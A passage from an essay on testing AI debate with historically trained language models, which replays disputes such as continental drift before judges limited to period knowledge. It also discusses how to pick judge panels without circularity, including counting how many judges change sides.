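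Telling a modern model to answer as if its memory ended in a given year would be easier, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) starts from this idea. But as with forecasts, the model may use what it learned later, so nobody could tell whether a debate persuaded it or it remembered the answer.

With a real period model, a developer could replay a dispute as follows:

1. Ask the model about the disputed claim, to make sure that no later knowledge has leaked in, and record its probability.
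2. Let two modern models debate the claim, quoting only texts from before the cutoff, and record the probability again.
3. Show the model the later evidence one item at a time, in the order in which it appeared, and record each change.
4. Reset the model and repeat with the evidence in a different order, or without the debate.

For the spiral nebulae, this would mean taking a judge who knows only what was known in 1913 and showing it the novae, then van Maanen's rotation measurements, then Hubble's Cepheids. The test would measure how far argument and each kind of evidence move a judge who sincerely believes the opposite. It could also be repeated without van Maanen's measurements, which historians cannot do with the 1920 debate.

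The list of disputes must include false claims that sounded as strange as the true ones, such as Percival Lowell's canals on Mars. Otherwise a judge that accepted every surprising claim would get a perfect score. There also aren't many well-documented disputes, and a short list makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Flipping a coin would get at least 12 out of 20 right about one time in four.

The bigger obstacle today is that these models are weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gets about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie-1930 scored 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 77.4%. Part of that gap comes from science that nobody knew in 1913. But if TypewriterLM rejected drift after a debate, we couldn't tell whether it was conservative or hadn't followed the argument. The replay first needs some easy debates, on questions where the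 period's view was correct, to test whether the judge can follow a debate.

A family like Ranke-4B would also allow a test of Planck's principle without waiting for scientists to die. Models of the same size, each trained on texts up to a later year, are a little like successive generations. A developer could record the cutoff at which models stop treating a claim as absurd, then test whether a model with an earlier cutoff also changes its answer when shown the same new evidence.

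### Choosing judges without knowing the answer

A developer could get the right verdict on drift by picking a judge trained on texts from 1975, but would know to pick that judge only if they already knew the answer. Selecting judges by what they believe is always circular in this way. Rahman and colleagues could sort people into mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims because experts had already checked the claims.

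A developer can choose judges by track record, without looking at the disputed question, by testing candidates on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This works for ordinary questions, but the most accomplished geologists of 1930 had excellent records and were wrong about continental drift. Giving better judges more weight also doesn't fix shared errors. When Kohli tried it, standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could use the correct answers.

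Picking judges whose mistakes differ would help more, but it runs into the same circular problem. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-judge panels from five strong AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the strong judges shared most of their mistakes. To find judges who err on different questions, a developer has to know which questions each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows this for the questions that matter. Past errors are some guide if the developer measures them on both true and false claims that sounded implausible at the time.

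Another option is to treat the two answers symmetrically. The developer fills half the panel with people who believe the claim and half with people who doubt it, and counts who changes sides instead of who wins the vote. Nobody has to know which half is right. At the switching rates in Carro and colleagues' main experiment (35% towards the right answer and 11% away from it), a true claim argued before 20 judges on each side would win over about seven doubters and lose about two believers. If the claim were false, the numbers would be the other way round. At these rates, each net switch towards the claim has a likelihood ratio of

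(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.11 / 0.89) ≈ 4.4.

Five independent net switches would give a ratio of about 1,600. But all 40 people read the same debate, so one misleading line can fool many of them at once. If the five switches gave only as much evidence as two independent ones, the ratio would be 19, just enough to raise the claim's probability from one in twenty to even odds.

This method could fail for two reasons. First, the switching rates come from fewer than a hundred people who weren't strongly committed to their views, on claims that weren't especially implausible. If the truth is very strange, doubters might rarely change their minds while believers return to the common-sense view, so the count would favor the wrong side. Second, few people believe strange claims. If one person in twenty believes the claim, the developer has to screen about 400 people to find 20 believers, and some of those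 will believe it for reasons that no argument would change.

Whatever the rule, the developer should fix the pool of judges and the screening questions before seeing the dispute, then draw the judges at random, so that neither the debaters nor the developer can shape the panel to favor an answer. The random draw can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone in the pool shares.
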